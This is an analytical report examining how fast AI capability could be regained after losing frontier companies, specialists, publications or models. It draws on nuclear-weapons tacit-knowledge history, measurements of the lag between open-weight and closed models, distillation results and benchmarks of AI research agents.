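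Some of their other cases can also be read in more than one way. Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, opened in 1952 with access to Los Alamos's documents, and its first two tests failed. Dennis blames a lack of tacit knowledge. But Livermore had chosen not to copy Los Alamos, and an untried design can fail even when experts build it. Iraq is stronger evidence, because it bought much of the equipment it wanted and searched the open literature thoroughly, but still had no bomb in 1991, after about fifteen years. A shortage of skilled people held it back, although an Israeli air raid in 1981 had also destroyed its most promising source of bomb material.

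MacKenzie and Spinardi qualified their conclusion in three ways. A country that knows a weapon is possible will commit more money and waste less of it. The Soviet Union, for example, could safely concentrate on one route at first, whereas the Americans had pursued several at once. Skills also survive in neighbouring industries, such as civil nuclear power. And someone might find a simpler way to build a bomb than any government has used. MacKenzie and Spinardi's newspaper summary of the research, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, says that nothing they found rules out a crude device made fairly quickly by people willing to cut corners.

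They saw no reason in principle why relearning a lost skill should be easier than learning it the first time. The time savings they allowed for came from knowing where to look, and these can be large. The United States took seven years to get from its first atomic test to its first hydrogen bomb test, partly because of doubts about whether a hydrogen bomb was possible. The Soviet Union took four years, Britain five and China three, though France took eight.

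### A delay rather than a barrier

Later writers on proliferation have mostly kept the observation about tacit knowledge but dropped the word "uninvention". Dennis calls missing tacit knowledge a "show slower" rather than a show stopper. A programme without it will probably fail more often at the start, cost more and take longer. Ritchie (2023), who supports disarmament, reaches a similar view in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*. A weapons programme needs money, institutions and trained recruits to keep going, and gets harder to reassemble as these disperse. Ritchie still thinks a disarmed state would probably succeed in rearming if it were determined enough to ignore the time and cost.

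After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments expected its unemployed weapons scientists to sell their skills abroad, but there was no mass exodus. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, found that successful nuclear weapons programmes almost never recruited foreigners for important work. They trained their own scientists, often by sending the first generation to civilian laboratories overseas. This supports the idea that people learn best from other people, but it also means that a state doesn't need the original experts if it can find teachers in a related field.

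One of Carrigan's examples shows how small the missing knowledge can be. Iranian engineers had ample information about centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, but many of theirs kept destroying themselves. The engineers eventually traced the fault to how technicians handled parts during assembly. Carrigan estimates that they lost a number of centrifuges and probably some weeks of work.

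### Three physicists and a library

Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) describes a 1964 test, close to a controlled experiment, in which the Livermore laboratory hired three young physicists with doctorates but no experience of nuclear weapons and asked them to design a bomb from unclassified sources. American officials called it the Nth Country Experiment because they wanted to know how many countries might eventually get the bomb.

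The three physicists began in a university library. To test an idea, they wrote a description of the test and handed it to an intermediary, who passed it to experienced designers. The designers calculated what would have happened and sent back the result. After three years of part-time work, the physicists submitted a design, and a Livermore expert eventually told them it would have produced an explosion on the scale of Hiroshima.

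For the design stage, this is strong evidence against the need for an apprenticeship. The three people spent less time on their design than a Livermore recruit supposedly needed to become useful. But they were only aiming for a weapon that would work, while the recruit had to learn to improve some of the most refined weapons in the world. One of the three said their big advantage over the pioneers was that "we knew it could work".

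Nautilus concludes that know-how was no longer an obstacle and only the nuclear material was. The experiment can't support a conclusion that strong, because nobody made or assembled the parts, and that kind of work had taken much of the effort at Los Alamos. The physicists also got reliable answers from experts whenever they proposed a test. A real newcomer would have had to build the test equipment, run the test and work out whether a bad result came from the idea or the equipment.

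If we apply the result to AI, it suggests that capable outsiders could recover the design of a frontier model from the literature in Case B, where papers and code survive but the specialists don't. It is much weaker evidence about whether they could get the design to run on a hundred thousand chips.

### A recipe with a missing ingredient

The United States itself later lost some of its knowledge of how to manufacture nuclear weapons. Until 1989, a plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made a classified material, code-named Fogbank, that was used in some American warheads. When the government decided in 2000 to refurbish one of those warheads, it needed more Fogbank. The plant had kept few records of the process, and almost everyone who knew it had retired or left. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, reported in 2009 that problems producing Fogbank had added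 $69 million to costs and at least a year to the schedule.

Los Alamos published its own account that year. Engineers had rebuilt the old process as faithfully as they could, but the product kept coming out wrong. They found that the process depended on an impurity in one of the original ingredients. The original workers hadn't known it mattered, and modern suppliers removed it by purifying the ingredient more thoroughly.

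So no one had recorded the missing knowledge or even known it, and keeping the old staff might not have been enough. The engineers found it by experiment, using the resources of a national laboratory and samples of the old material for comparison. A year and $69 million is modest for a government. But this was a single material, and a field that had lost a hundred such details might have to rediscover them one at a time.

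A trained model could easily depend on details that its makers never noticed, such as a quirk in how a program filters web pages. But a computer can copy a program and a dataset exactly, including the details nobody noticed. An engineer in Case B who reruns the original files would reproduce the quirk without having to know about it. In Cases C and D, where the code is gone, the engineer would have to rewrite the filter from a general idea of what it did, and might well leave the quirk out.

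### What is tacit in machine learning?

Some of the written record of machine learning is short. In February 2026 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, published microgpt, a program of about 200 lines that trains a very small transformer and generates text with it, without using a machine-learning library. The program is far too slow for practical use, but it contains everything essential to the method.

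Karpathy's nanochat, released in October 2025, uses about 8,000 lines of code to train a chatbot from raw text, including pretraining and instruction tuning. The basic recipe ran in around four hours on a rented server with eight Nvidia H100 chips and cost about $100. Karpathy compared the resulting model to a kindergartner. It is too limited to do anyone's job, but a programmer can make one without having met a machine-learning researcher. In Collins's study, by contrast, no laboratory built a working laser without personal contact with people who had already built one.

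The published instructions for larger systems are longer. DeepSeek's December 2024 report on its V3 model describes the architecture, the training settings and how its engineers divided the work among their chips. Olmo 3's release also includes its training data. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, by contrast, OpenAI withheld even the model's size and how the company had built the training dataset.

An unpublished data recipe is secret but not tacit, because it is stored in the company's files as code and settings that any employee with access could copy. Case A, which deletes the private knowledge of frontier companies, would destroy the recipe, but Case B would not. People who argue that AI skill is impossible to replicate often confuse secret knowledge with tacit knowledge, and much of what an outsider lacks may be a few files.

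The same confusion makes pay hard to interpret. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, claimed that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A company might pay that much for rare judgement, for knowledge of what a rival has already tried, or for a few months' lead. If a developer spends $10 billion a year on computing, an engineer who makes that computing 1% more productive is worth $100 million a year, even if a replacement could learn to do the same within a year. High pay shows that experience is valuable in a race, but we can't infer from it how long that experience would take to regain.

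Attempts to reproduce published results are more informative. *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019) reports Edward Raff's attempts to reimplement the methods in 255 machine-learning papers without using their authors' code. He succeeded with 63.5%. He succeeded much more often when the authors answered his questions, which is close to what Collins found with the laser. However, authors who reply to strangers may also write clearer papers.

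Raff worked from papers, so his failure rate of more than a third doesn't directly apply to Case C or D, where rebuilders would have neither papers nor code. It is probably too high for Case B, where they would have the papers and whatever code their authors had kept. The rate also counts every paper equally, though some matter far more than others. Thousands of people have reimplemented the transformer, and a group that failed to reproduce an obscure refinement would lose little.

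Large training runs provide the best evidence that some of the knowledge is a craft, learned through practice. In 2022 Meta published the logbook of OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion parameters that it trained on 992 chips. Over about two months, hardware failures forced the engineers to restart the run by hand at least 35 times, and they replaced more than 100 machines. When the loss began to climb, they went back to an earlier checkpoint, lowered the learning rate and tried again, apparently learning as they went.

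Two years later Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips. During one 54-day period the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times, or about once every three hours. Engineers had to intervene substantially only three times, because software handled the other stops. Meta had turned part of its engineers' experience into code, much as manufacturers built technicians' skill into PCR machines.

This makes Case B less severe than it looks and Case C more severe. Case B removes the people who used to keep training runs going, but keeps the software that now does much of that work. Case C removes the software too, so a group would have to rediscover what the engineers of 2022 had learned, on clusters many times larger than the ones those engineers used.

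### Cheap experiments and expensive ones

Software should generally be easier to recover than a hardware craft, because a beginner can make mistakes quickly and cheaply. A single server could repeat the basic nanochat run more than 2,000 times in a year for roughly $220,000. After each run, the beginner could tell from one number whether a change had helped. Engineers can also send each other whole experiments, whereas the Moscow physicists had to show visitors how to mount a crystal. When one person finds a better setting, everyone else can use it the same day.

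Nuclear weapons were close to the opposite extreme. Tests were expensive and politically awkward, and a nuclear explosion destroys nearby instruments almost at once, so designers usually learned the overall result but not what had happened inside. MacKenzie and Spinardi report that a computer program could even predict a result correctly for the wrong reasons. With so little feedback, it isn't surprising that a designer took ten years to train.

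Large training runs fall somewhere between these extremes. The same chips can complete at most four three-month runs a year, and few organisations can afford the chips. But engineers can see the loss at every step. They can stop the run, return to a saved version, change one setting and continue, which no weapons designer could do. They may therefore learn dozens of lessons from a single run, if someone works out what went wrong.

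Lessons from small runs don't always hold for large ones, as OpenAI's 2020 advice on parameters and text showed. Engineers can have this problem even when scaling up their own work. DeepSeek reported that it had no unrecoverable loss spikes while training V3 and never had to return to an earlier checkpoint. Its engineers still needed new remedies for the jumps in V4's loss, although they had all the company's files and had recently trained one of the best open-weight models.

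Judgement about what to try next may take longer to rebuild than skill at running the machines. Researchers have to decide which of a hundred promising results from small experiments to include in the next large training run, and they may wait months to learn whether they chose well. The later stages of training, which have little theory behind them, depend heavily on such choices. No study has measured how quickly newcomers acquire this judgement. They could learn from surviving papers which choices worked, but papers seldom include the many that failed.

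For a rich government, the delay caused by mistakes at the largest scale would be a bigger problem than the expense. The Allen Institute's figures imply a price of about $2 per chip-hour, so a fault that wastes two weeks of work on 100,000 chips would cost about $67 million, slightly less than the Fogbank problem cost. A government could pay for dozens of these failures, but the engineers would have to understand each one before they could be confident that the next run wouldn't fail in the same way.

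## How fast have outsiders matched frontier models?

Case A removes the frontier companies' staff and private files but leaves the rest of the field intact. Outsiders have worked in similar conditions whenever a company announced a new model without publishing the details. The time they took to match those models is the most direct evidence of how quickly a trained team can regain a known level of capability from public information.

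### Copying GPT-3

In May 2020 OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. The paper described the design and the main training settings, but OpenAI kept the parameters private and let outsiders use the model only through its servers. Rethink Priorities' late-2022 study *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* traced what other developers did next.

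DeepMind had Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, within seven months. DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and chips. According to Rethink Priorities, they hadn't built such a model sooner because they hadn't seen how useful it would be, or how predictably it would improve with size. Rethink Priorities estimates that if OpenAI had published nothing, another developer would have taken about six months to discover either a model as capable as GPT-3 or the scaling laws behind it, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months.

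The first deliberate copy that the study counted as a success took much longer. Meta released OPT-175B in May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3. But the project lasted only about eleven weeks, so Meta seems to have spent most of those 23 months on other things. The core team had 11 people, compared with 25 for GPT-3. Computing for the final training run cost about $1.7 million, or $6 million including trial and error, compared with roughly $12 million and $49 million for GPT-3. Newer chips account for much of the saving, and better public software for large training runs also helped.

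Rethink Priorities ranks access to computing power as the main obstacle to copying GPT-3, followed by expertise. Ideas and data mattered less, since most of the ideas were public and the data was cheap. Money could replace some skill. With a computing budget of about $2 million, only the three to seven best laboratories could have copied the model. With $10 million, a team could afford more failures, and about four people would have been enough if they had a combined two years' experience of training models with at least a billion parameters. A well-funded group in Case A could meet that requirement fairly easily, but it would still need some experienced people.

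EleutherAI, an independent research collective, set out to replicate GPT-3 but hadn't managed it when the study appeared. Meta's success with OPT-175B is also doubtful. Cottier, the study's author, counted a copy as successful if its test scores were within 2% of the original's, but he later wrote that he probably wouldn't class OPT-175B as a replication if he were starting again. The next candidate is GLM-130B, from Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI, which Cottier thought was probably better than GPT-3. It appeared in August 2022, 27 months after GPT-3.

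### AlphaFold 2 and o1

In late 2020 DeepMind's protein-structure system, AlphaFold 2, won an international contest by a wide margin. An academic team led from David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington then built its own version, RoseTTAFold. According to Epoch AI, the team knew that AlphaFold 2 compared related protein sequences using attention and that DeepMind had trained the whole system together, but it didn't know the exact architecture or training objective. DeepMind published those details on 15 July 2021, the same day RoseTTAFold appeared.

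On the contest's proteins, RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on a measure of how closely the predicted shapes matched the real ones, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. Its final training took four weeks on 64 chips, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, half its estimate for AlphaFold 2. So with an outline of the method and the knowledge that the problem was solvable, a group of specialists came within about ten points of AlphaFold 2 in seven months, at a price a university could pay. Nobody can say how long closing the gap would have taken, because DeepMind then published the method.

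OpenAI's o1 drew a faster response from better-equipped rivals. When OpenAI released a preview in September 2024, it said it had used reinforcement learning to make the model reason at length before answering, but it didn't publish the method and hid the model's raw reasoning from users. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts R1 130 days behind the first closed model to reach the same score on a broad index. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* describes R1 as the first really capable open reasoning model but finds that it didn't fully catch up on WeirdML, a benchmark on which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems.

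R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Epoch AI guesses that o1 took ten times as much, but calls that figure speculative. More than four-fifths of R1's compute went into DeepSeek-V3, the general model it was built on, which DeepSeek finished in December. The 130 days therefore measure how quickly a strong company could add one new stage to a model it was building anyway. Epoch AI has also heard a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the idea behind o1 within about two weeks of its announcement, but OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before anyone outside heard of it.

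### Companies that started late

Elon Musk announced xAI in July 2023, with a dozen founders who included former researchers from OpenAI, DeepMind and Google. It released Grok 3 19 months later, in February 2025, after building a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia chips in Memphis. Epoch AI gives a small version of Grok 3 a score of 141.2 on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. OpenAI's o3-mini, released in January 2025, scores 141.6.

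xAI appears to have made up for inexperience with computing power. Its next model, Grok 4, scored 147.4 in July 2025, and a month later OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150.0. Epoch AI puts the training compute at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4 and 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5. Both figures are speculative, but if they are roughly right, xAI used nearly eight times as much compute for a slightly weaker model.

Meta was an established AI developer that had fallen behind. In June 2025 it formed a new laboratory under Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, and hired heavily from its rivals. The new team's first model, Muse Spark, came out on 8 April 2026, a little over nine months later, and scored 155.1. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 155.3 two months earlier, and the strongest version of GPT-5.4, released in March, scored 157.7.

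Both companies are weaker evidence for Case A than Meta's copy of GPT-3 or the protein work, because they recruited the people who would be gone in that case.

| Target | Copier | What was public | Staff | Computing | Time | How close |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | DeepMind's Gopher | paper | existing laboratory | its own chips | 7 months | better |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Meta's OPT-175B | paper, paid access to the model, training software | core team of 11 | 992 chips, about $6 million in all | 23 months | roughly equal, but disputed |
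| AlphaFold 2, late 2020 | RoseTTAFold | contest results, outline of the design | small academic team | 64 chips for 4 weeks | 7 months | 80.3% against 90.2% |
| o1, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | general idea, access to the model | existing company | 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 4 months | close to the preview |
| Frontier of early 2025 | xAI's Grok 3 | literature, access to rival models | 12 founders, then many hires | 100,000 chips at first | 19 months from launch | near the frontier |
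| Frontier of early 2026 | Meta's Muse Spark | literature, access to rival models | rebuilt team | Meta's data centres | 9 months from the rebuilding | about 2 months behind |

The times in the table have different starting points. Those for xAI and Meta are counted from the day a team formed, and the rest from the day the public learned of the target, whether or not anyone had begun to copy it.

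### How far behind are open-weight models?

Open-weight models provide a steadier record because developers release them often and anyone can test them. They also matter directly to Case A, since they would survive the loss.

Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. For each day, it took the open-weight model with the highest score on its index and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. It resampled the test results many times, recalculated both models' scores, and counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples. This is a generous standard, and requiring the open model's score to be strictly higher raises the 2026 average to six months.

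The longer figure seems more accurate. The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the gain from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which took OpenAI eight and a half months. Epoch AI also says its method may understate the lag, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder at the public ones, and because the leading companies don't always release their best models.

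The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar lag in hacking skills. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, it gave each model five attempts at 70 short problems, ranging from some a data analyst might manage to some that need an expert. Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it.

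AISI also ran the models in a simulated company network with about 20 machines, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek's model did worse than one released seven months earlier that had not been at the frontier. The network has no active defenders. AISI trusts this result less than the one from the short problems, because it has only a few such networks and can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. The lag of 4 to 7 months was shorter than the 6 to 10 months AISI had measured in 2025. But in April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps in hacking skill that AISI had recorded, and no open model had yet matched them. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart,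 judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weight model for hacking at its release but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

The lag hadn't clearly shrunk or grown by the end of the year. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported the lag in its title for Zhipu AI's next model, GLM-5.3. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, gives a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture. On a general index in early December, Raschka put the best Chinese open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, three months behind and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, six months behind.

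For new releases, Raschka measures each open model's lag on the day its parameters become public, when the lag is smallest. He counts back from that day to the release of the first closed model with at least the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on its release in November and 93 days behind a month later, because no better open model had replaced it. By the same method, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind in 2024. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that on WeirdML it was the first open model to match GPT-4, which had taken open developers more than a year. Both can be true, because an open release can pass GPT-4 and come close to its successor on the same day.

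Private tests suggest a longer lag. *How far behind are open models* found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Part of the difference between public and private results may come from how the private tests are run. To keep their questions secret, testers may use outside companies to host the open models, and some of those companies may run the models badly.

Test scores are also a poor guide to whether a model can do paid work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, claim that nobody used R1 for anything of economic value, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks that have earned Anthropic so much money. "Nobody" is surely an exaggeration, but if they are even half right, making a useful substitute for o1 took longer than the four months needed to match its test scores in 2025.

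Based on this evidence, outsiders seem to be four to eight months behind the frontier in 2026. If the frontier companies vanished overnight, the outsiders' models and the teams that made them would remain. At their usual pace, those teams would probably regain the lost level in under a year. Their progress might be slower, though, because some of them distill the closed models that would be lost.

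### Can copying make up for a tenfold shortage of computing?

Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. In April 2026 Epoch AI argued that companies in their position probably can't make up such a gap with better ideas.

The argument depends on whether an idea helps the poorer company more than the richer one. If both can use it, a tenfold gap stays tenfold. Richer companies can run more experiments and pay more for staff, so they probably find more new ideas. They can also copy from poorer ones, as OpenAI can by reading DeepSeek's papers. Even a company that understood a rival's method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the rival would keep improving in that time. Epoch AI also cites an economic estimate that when other firms in a field raise their research spending by 10%, a firm's own market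 value rises by 2% to 3%, which is a small benefit compared with a tenfold gap. The exception is distillation, which Epoch AI thinks could narrow the gap several-fold.

Epoch AI's own data allow a rough test. Each row below pairs a closed model with an open-weight model that later reached about the same score:

| Closed model | Compute (FLOP) | Score | Open-weight model | Compute (FLOP) | Score | Delay |
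|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 142.0 | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 142.2 | 3 months |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 | 5 months |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 | Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 | 6 months |

The open-weight developers used less training compute in all three pairs, by factors of about 8, 120 and 11. The factor of 120 is for the pair with Grok 4, which probably used compute wastefully, so the other two pairs are more typical. They suggest that a company with a tenth of the training compute can come close to a fixed level of capability within half a year.

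General progress in methods is too slow to explain this. If the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of 3 a year, it falls by a factor of about 1.7 between GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5. At a factor of 10 a year, it falls by a factor of about 3. Moonshot AI needed a reduction by a factor of 11, leaving a factor of roughly four to seven unexplained. Distillation or training aimed at the tests could account for much of that. The gap may also be smaller than it appears, because the compute figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are guesses and the error ranges on the scores overlap. Three chosen pairs of models aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

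The pairs are still compatible with Epoch AI's conclusion about competing at the frontier. By the time Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5, OpenAI had already released GPT-5.2, which scored 153.7. A roughly constant lag means that followers advance about as fast as the leaders, so they keep matching earlier models without catching up to the newest ones.

A larger chip shortage might slow the Chinese companies down. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from November 2026, suggests that their lag could grow to nine months. The United States had tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese firms, Zhipu AI had reportedly postponed releases because it lacked chips, and American companies were making distillation harder. The article doesn't explain the basis for the nine-month estimate, and Raschka's December reading for Kimi K3.1 Pro shows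 no such jump. But Moonshot AI released that model in early November, too soon for the new rules to have had much effect.

Rebuilders may not face the compute gap. In Case A, the frontier companies' chips survive, and a government could give them to whoever remained. The open-weight teams would then have far more computing power than they had ever used. xAI's record suggests that this would help a great deal, though its engineers had brought experience from the frontier companies.

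### What every copier had

These copiers had trained staff and the field's papers, and most could also query the model they were copying. The RoseTTAFold team couldn't query AlphaFold 2, but it had the contest results and a laboratory that had spent more than two decades on the same problem. Meta's 11 people worked at a company full of machine-learning engineers. No group has learned the subject from nothing and then matched the frontier.

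The lags also leave out the years of work that came before. DeepSeek answered o1 in four months because it already had a trained staff, working software and a nearly finished base model, so that lag doesn't measure how long a group starting from scratch would need.

The starting dates are also uncertain. Rethink Priorities estimates that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for about four months and that DeepMind held back the Gopher paper for nine, so a lag counted from the announcement understates how far behind the copiers were. The lag can also overstate how long copying takes, because a company may wait a year before deciding that a model is worth copying, as Meta seems to have done. A rebuilding effort with a government's full support would start without that delay.

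The lag figures are also biased towards success, because they track only the best open-weight model at the time and exclude the many developers who never came close. With dozens of independent teams, one is likely to make the right choices early. A single national project would have to make those choices itself or run several competing teams.

The times are therefore lower bounds for Cases C and D, where the specialists and the literature are both gone. They are probably lower bounds for Case B too, but this is less certain because newcomers would still have the frontier companies' private code and data recipes, which no copier has had. Newcomers who could simply rerun those files might need less time than Meta took to match GPT-3. But if the files failed on new chips or at a new scale, the newcomers would have nobody to ask. Even the four-person team in Rethink Priorities' estimate had two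 years of experience between them.

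## Could surviving AI systems restore the field?

Newcomers whose training run failed would have no specialist to ask in Case B, C or D. In Case C they could still ask the trained models, which are gone in Case D. Much of the lost literature was in the models' training text, so a newcomer who asked how people train such a system would get a usable answer within seconds.

Case C also leaves the existing capability in place. Anyone with enough chips could immediately run the surviving models and use them as before. The group would have lost only the means of making new ones. Deleting the papers while the models survive therefore removes much less than it seems to, though how much less depends on what the models can do as an archive, a teacher and a researcher.

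### The model as an archive

A trained model is easy to copy. At one byte per parameter, the larger DeepSeek-V4 model takes up 1.6 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. Meta announced in March 2025 that its Llama models had passed a billion downloads. Many of those were repeat downloads by servers, but if only one in a thousand left a lasting copy, a million copies would exist.

The strongest closed models are stored in far fewer places. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers. Of the 20 who gave a clear view on whether companies would release models able to do AI research, half expected companies to keep such models to themselves. Some mentioned the risk that rivals would distill them. Case C assumes that every model survives, but in a real loss the best models might not, even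 though the widely copied ones almost certainly would.

Small models can store textbook material well. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) set programming problems that each called for one of 20 classic algorithms, such as Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest route through a network. They tested models of 4 to 31 billion parameters, the smallest of which would fit on a cheap memory stick. The models wrote working code for nearly all of the problems with no library to consult.

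But the models relied heavily on algorithms' names. When Zhao and colleagues stopped four models from generating the words in an algorithm's name, the models' average success rate fell by 23 percentage points, with the largest drops on the harder algorithms. Although nothing would block the names in Case C, the result suggests that newcomers should begin by asking the models for a long list of technical terms, because questions that use the right term are more likely to get the right answer.

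Classic algorithms, gradient descent and the transformer appear in thousands of documents. DeepSeek's remedy for jumps in the loss may appear in only a few, so a model is less likely to reproduce it correctly. The newest methods would be missing altogether. Developers finish collecting training text before they release a model, usually months before, so the text can't include that model's technical report. The archive would lack roughly the last year of published work, which by the earlier estimates is worth a factor of 3 to 6 in training compute.

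Company secrets would be missing too, since a model holds no record of how its developer trained it. It may also be unable to explain how it does what it does. In *I don’t think we are close to “AI scientists”*, Timothy B. Lee writes that he pasted nine paragraphs of an unpublished essay into ChatGPT, which correctly named him as the author but couldn't give a specific reason. Similarly, a model may write good training code without being able to explain why a setting works.

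Models also invent details, and a newcomer couldn't look up the correct ones. A small training run would expose many of these errors. For example, a bad learning rate shows up in the loss within minutes. Settings that matter only in the largest runs are harder to check. Comparing answers from several models would help less than it seems, because they could easily repeat the same mistake. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, point out that almost all modern models learned from the web, either directly or through other models' output.

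### The model as a teacher

In ordinary pretraining, the student model learns from the one token that actually came next. Distillation in the strict sense replaces that single answer with the teacher model's whole list of probabilities. At each position in the text, training reduces

loss = Σ p_teacher(token) × log [p_teacher(token) / p_student(token)]

with the sum running over every possible next token. If a sentence begins "The cat sat on the", the text itself might show only that the next word was "mat". The teacher's probabilities also show that "floor" would have been reasonable and "algebra" would not. The student therefore gets more information from each token and needs fewer of them.

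AI companies also use "distillation" for a looser method, in which the student trains on text that the teacher generated. A company copying a rival's closed model can usually use only this method. Rebuilders in Case C would have the teacher's parameters, so they could use either.

The best-known example comes from DeepSeek, which used R1 to teach several smaller Qwen models made by Alibaba. Epoch AI compiled the results on two sets of competition mathematics (AIME and MATH) and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions:

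| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Distillation looks much less effective on GPQA than on MATH. On MATH, a student with 7 billion parameters comes within five points of its teacher. Each GPQA question has four options, so guessing scores 25%, and the smallest student does only a little better than that. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range of abilities.

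The teaching material came to only about 800,000 examples, or 4 billion tokens, which is less than a thousandth of the text in Olmo 3's pretraining mix. One AMD server running the smaller DeepSeek-V4 model at its reported speed could generate that much text in about five weeks. However, the Qwen student models had already been pretrained on an enormous amount of text. Rebuilders could start from the same models, which also survive in Case C, but a group that wanted a new, larger model would have to pretrain it first.

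Epoch AI roughly estimates that distillation would make training a model several times cheaper. The evidence includes the Allen Institute's Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Epoch AI treats that saving as an upper limit on distillation's contribution, because the Allen Institute had changed other things too. Epoch AI also thinks that reasoning well across many kinds of task takes large-scale reinforcement learning, so rebuilders would have to recreate the test environments and the programs that check answers.

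A surviving model could help with that too. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes an employee of a frontier company who used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand such environments. Developers also use models on a huge scale to filter training data and grade answers. In Case C, a surviving model could filter the raw web again.

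Levine and colleagues showed that a modern model's grading can help train a model that knows nothing of the modern world. They trained talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters, on English text published before 1931. They taught it to answer requests using material such as etiquette manuals and cookbooks, then trained it to favour replies that Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated highly. Its average score for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. The researchers were reluctant to use a modern judge because this stage had left an earlier version of talkie writing in listicles, but people rebuilding AI would want their model to pick up modern habits.

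All of this is more useful for regaining a fixed level of capability than for catching up with a frontier that keeps advancing. A student model can learn to do most of what its teacher can, and with more pretraining it may do better, but going much further takes new research.

### The model as a researcher

Toner and colleagues divide AI research into two kinds of work. Research engineers write the code for experiments, fix bugs and keep runs from crashing. Research scientists decide which ideas to test and make sense of unexpected results. The workshop found that most of AI's value was in engineering, especially coding, where a group of newcomers would be weakest.

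Several benchmarks test this ability by asking AI agents to repeat known research. An agent here is a language model connected to tools that let it write a program, run it and act on the result without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's PaperBench, released in April 2025, asked agents to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers without using the original code. The best agent in the original tests earned 21% of the marks. On three of the papers, people who had or were studying for doctorates in machine learning scored 41% after 48 hours, while the best agent on those three scored 27%.

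Meta's speedrunning benchmark, from June 2025, is closer to improving a training method. Volunteers had been competing to train a small language model as fast as possible, and the script for each record was kept. In the benchmark, an agent starts with the script for one record and tries to match the next record. The agents of the time struggled to do so even when the researchers described the improvement to them.

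Models have improved a great deal since then, so newer ones would probably score higher. In a related Anthropic test, a model tries to speed up the training code for a small language model. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and that Claude Opus 4.5 made it more than 16 times faster six months later. Anthropic designed the test, ran it and published the results itself.

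Much of the evidence from inside the companies is also self-reported. Toner and colleagues cite Anthropic's claim that its security engineers resolve certain faults three times as fast with Claude, and a researcher who said that on well-chosen tasks a model could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. They believe heavy use of these tools is real, but also cite a study in which AI slowed developers down. None of these figures measures how well a model would serve people who couldn't choose tasks well or spot a bad answer.

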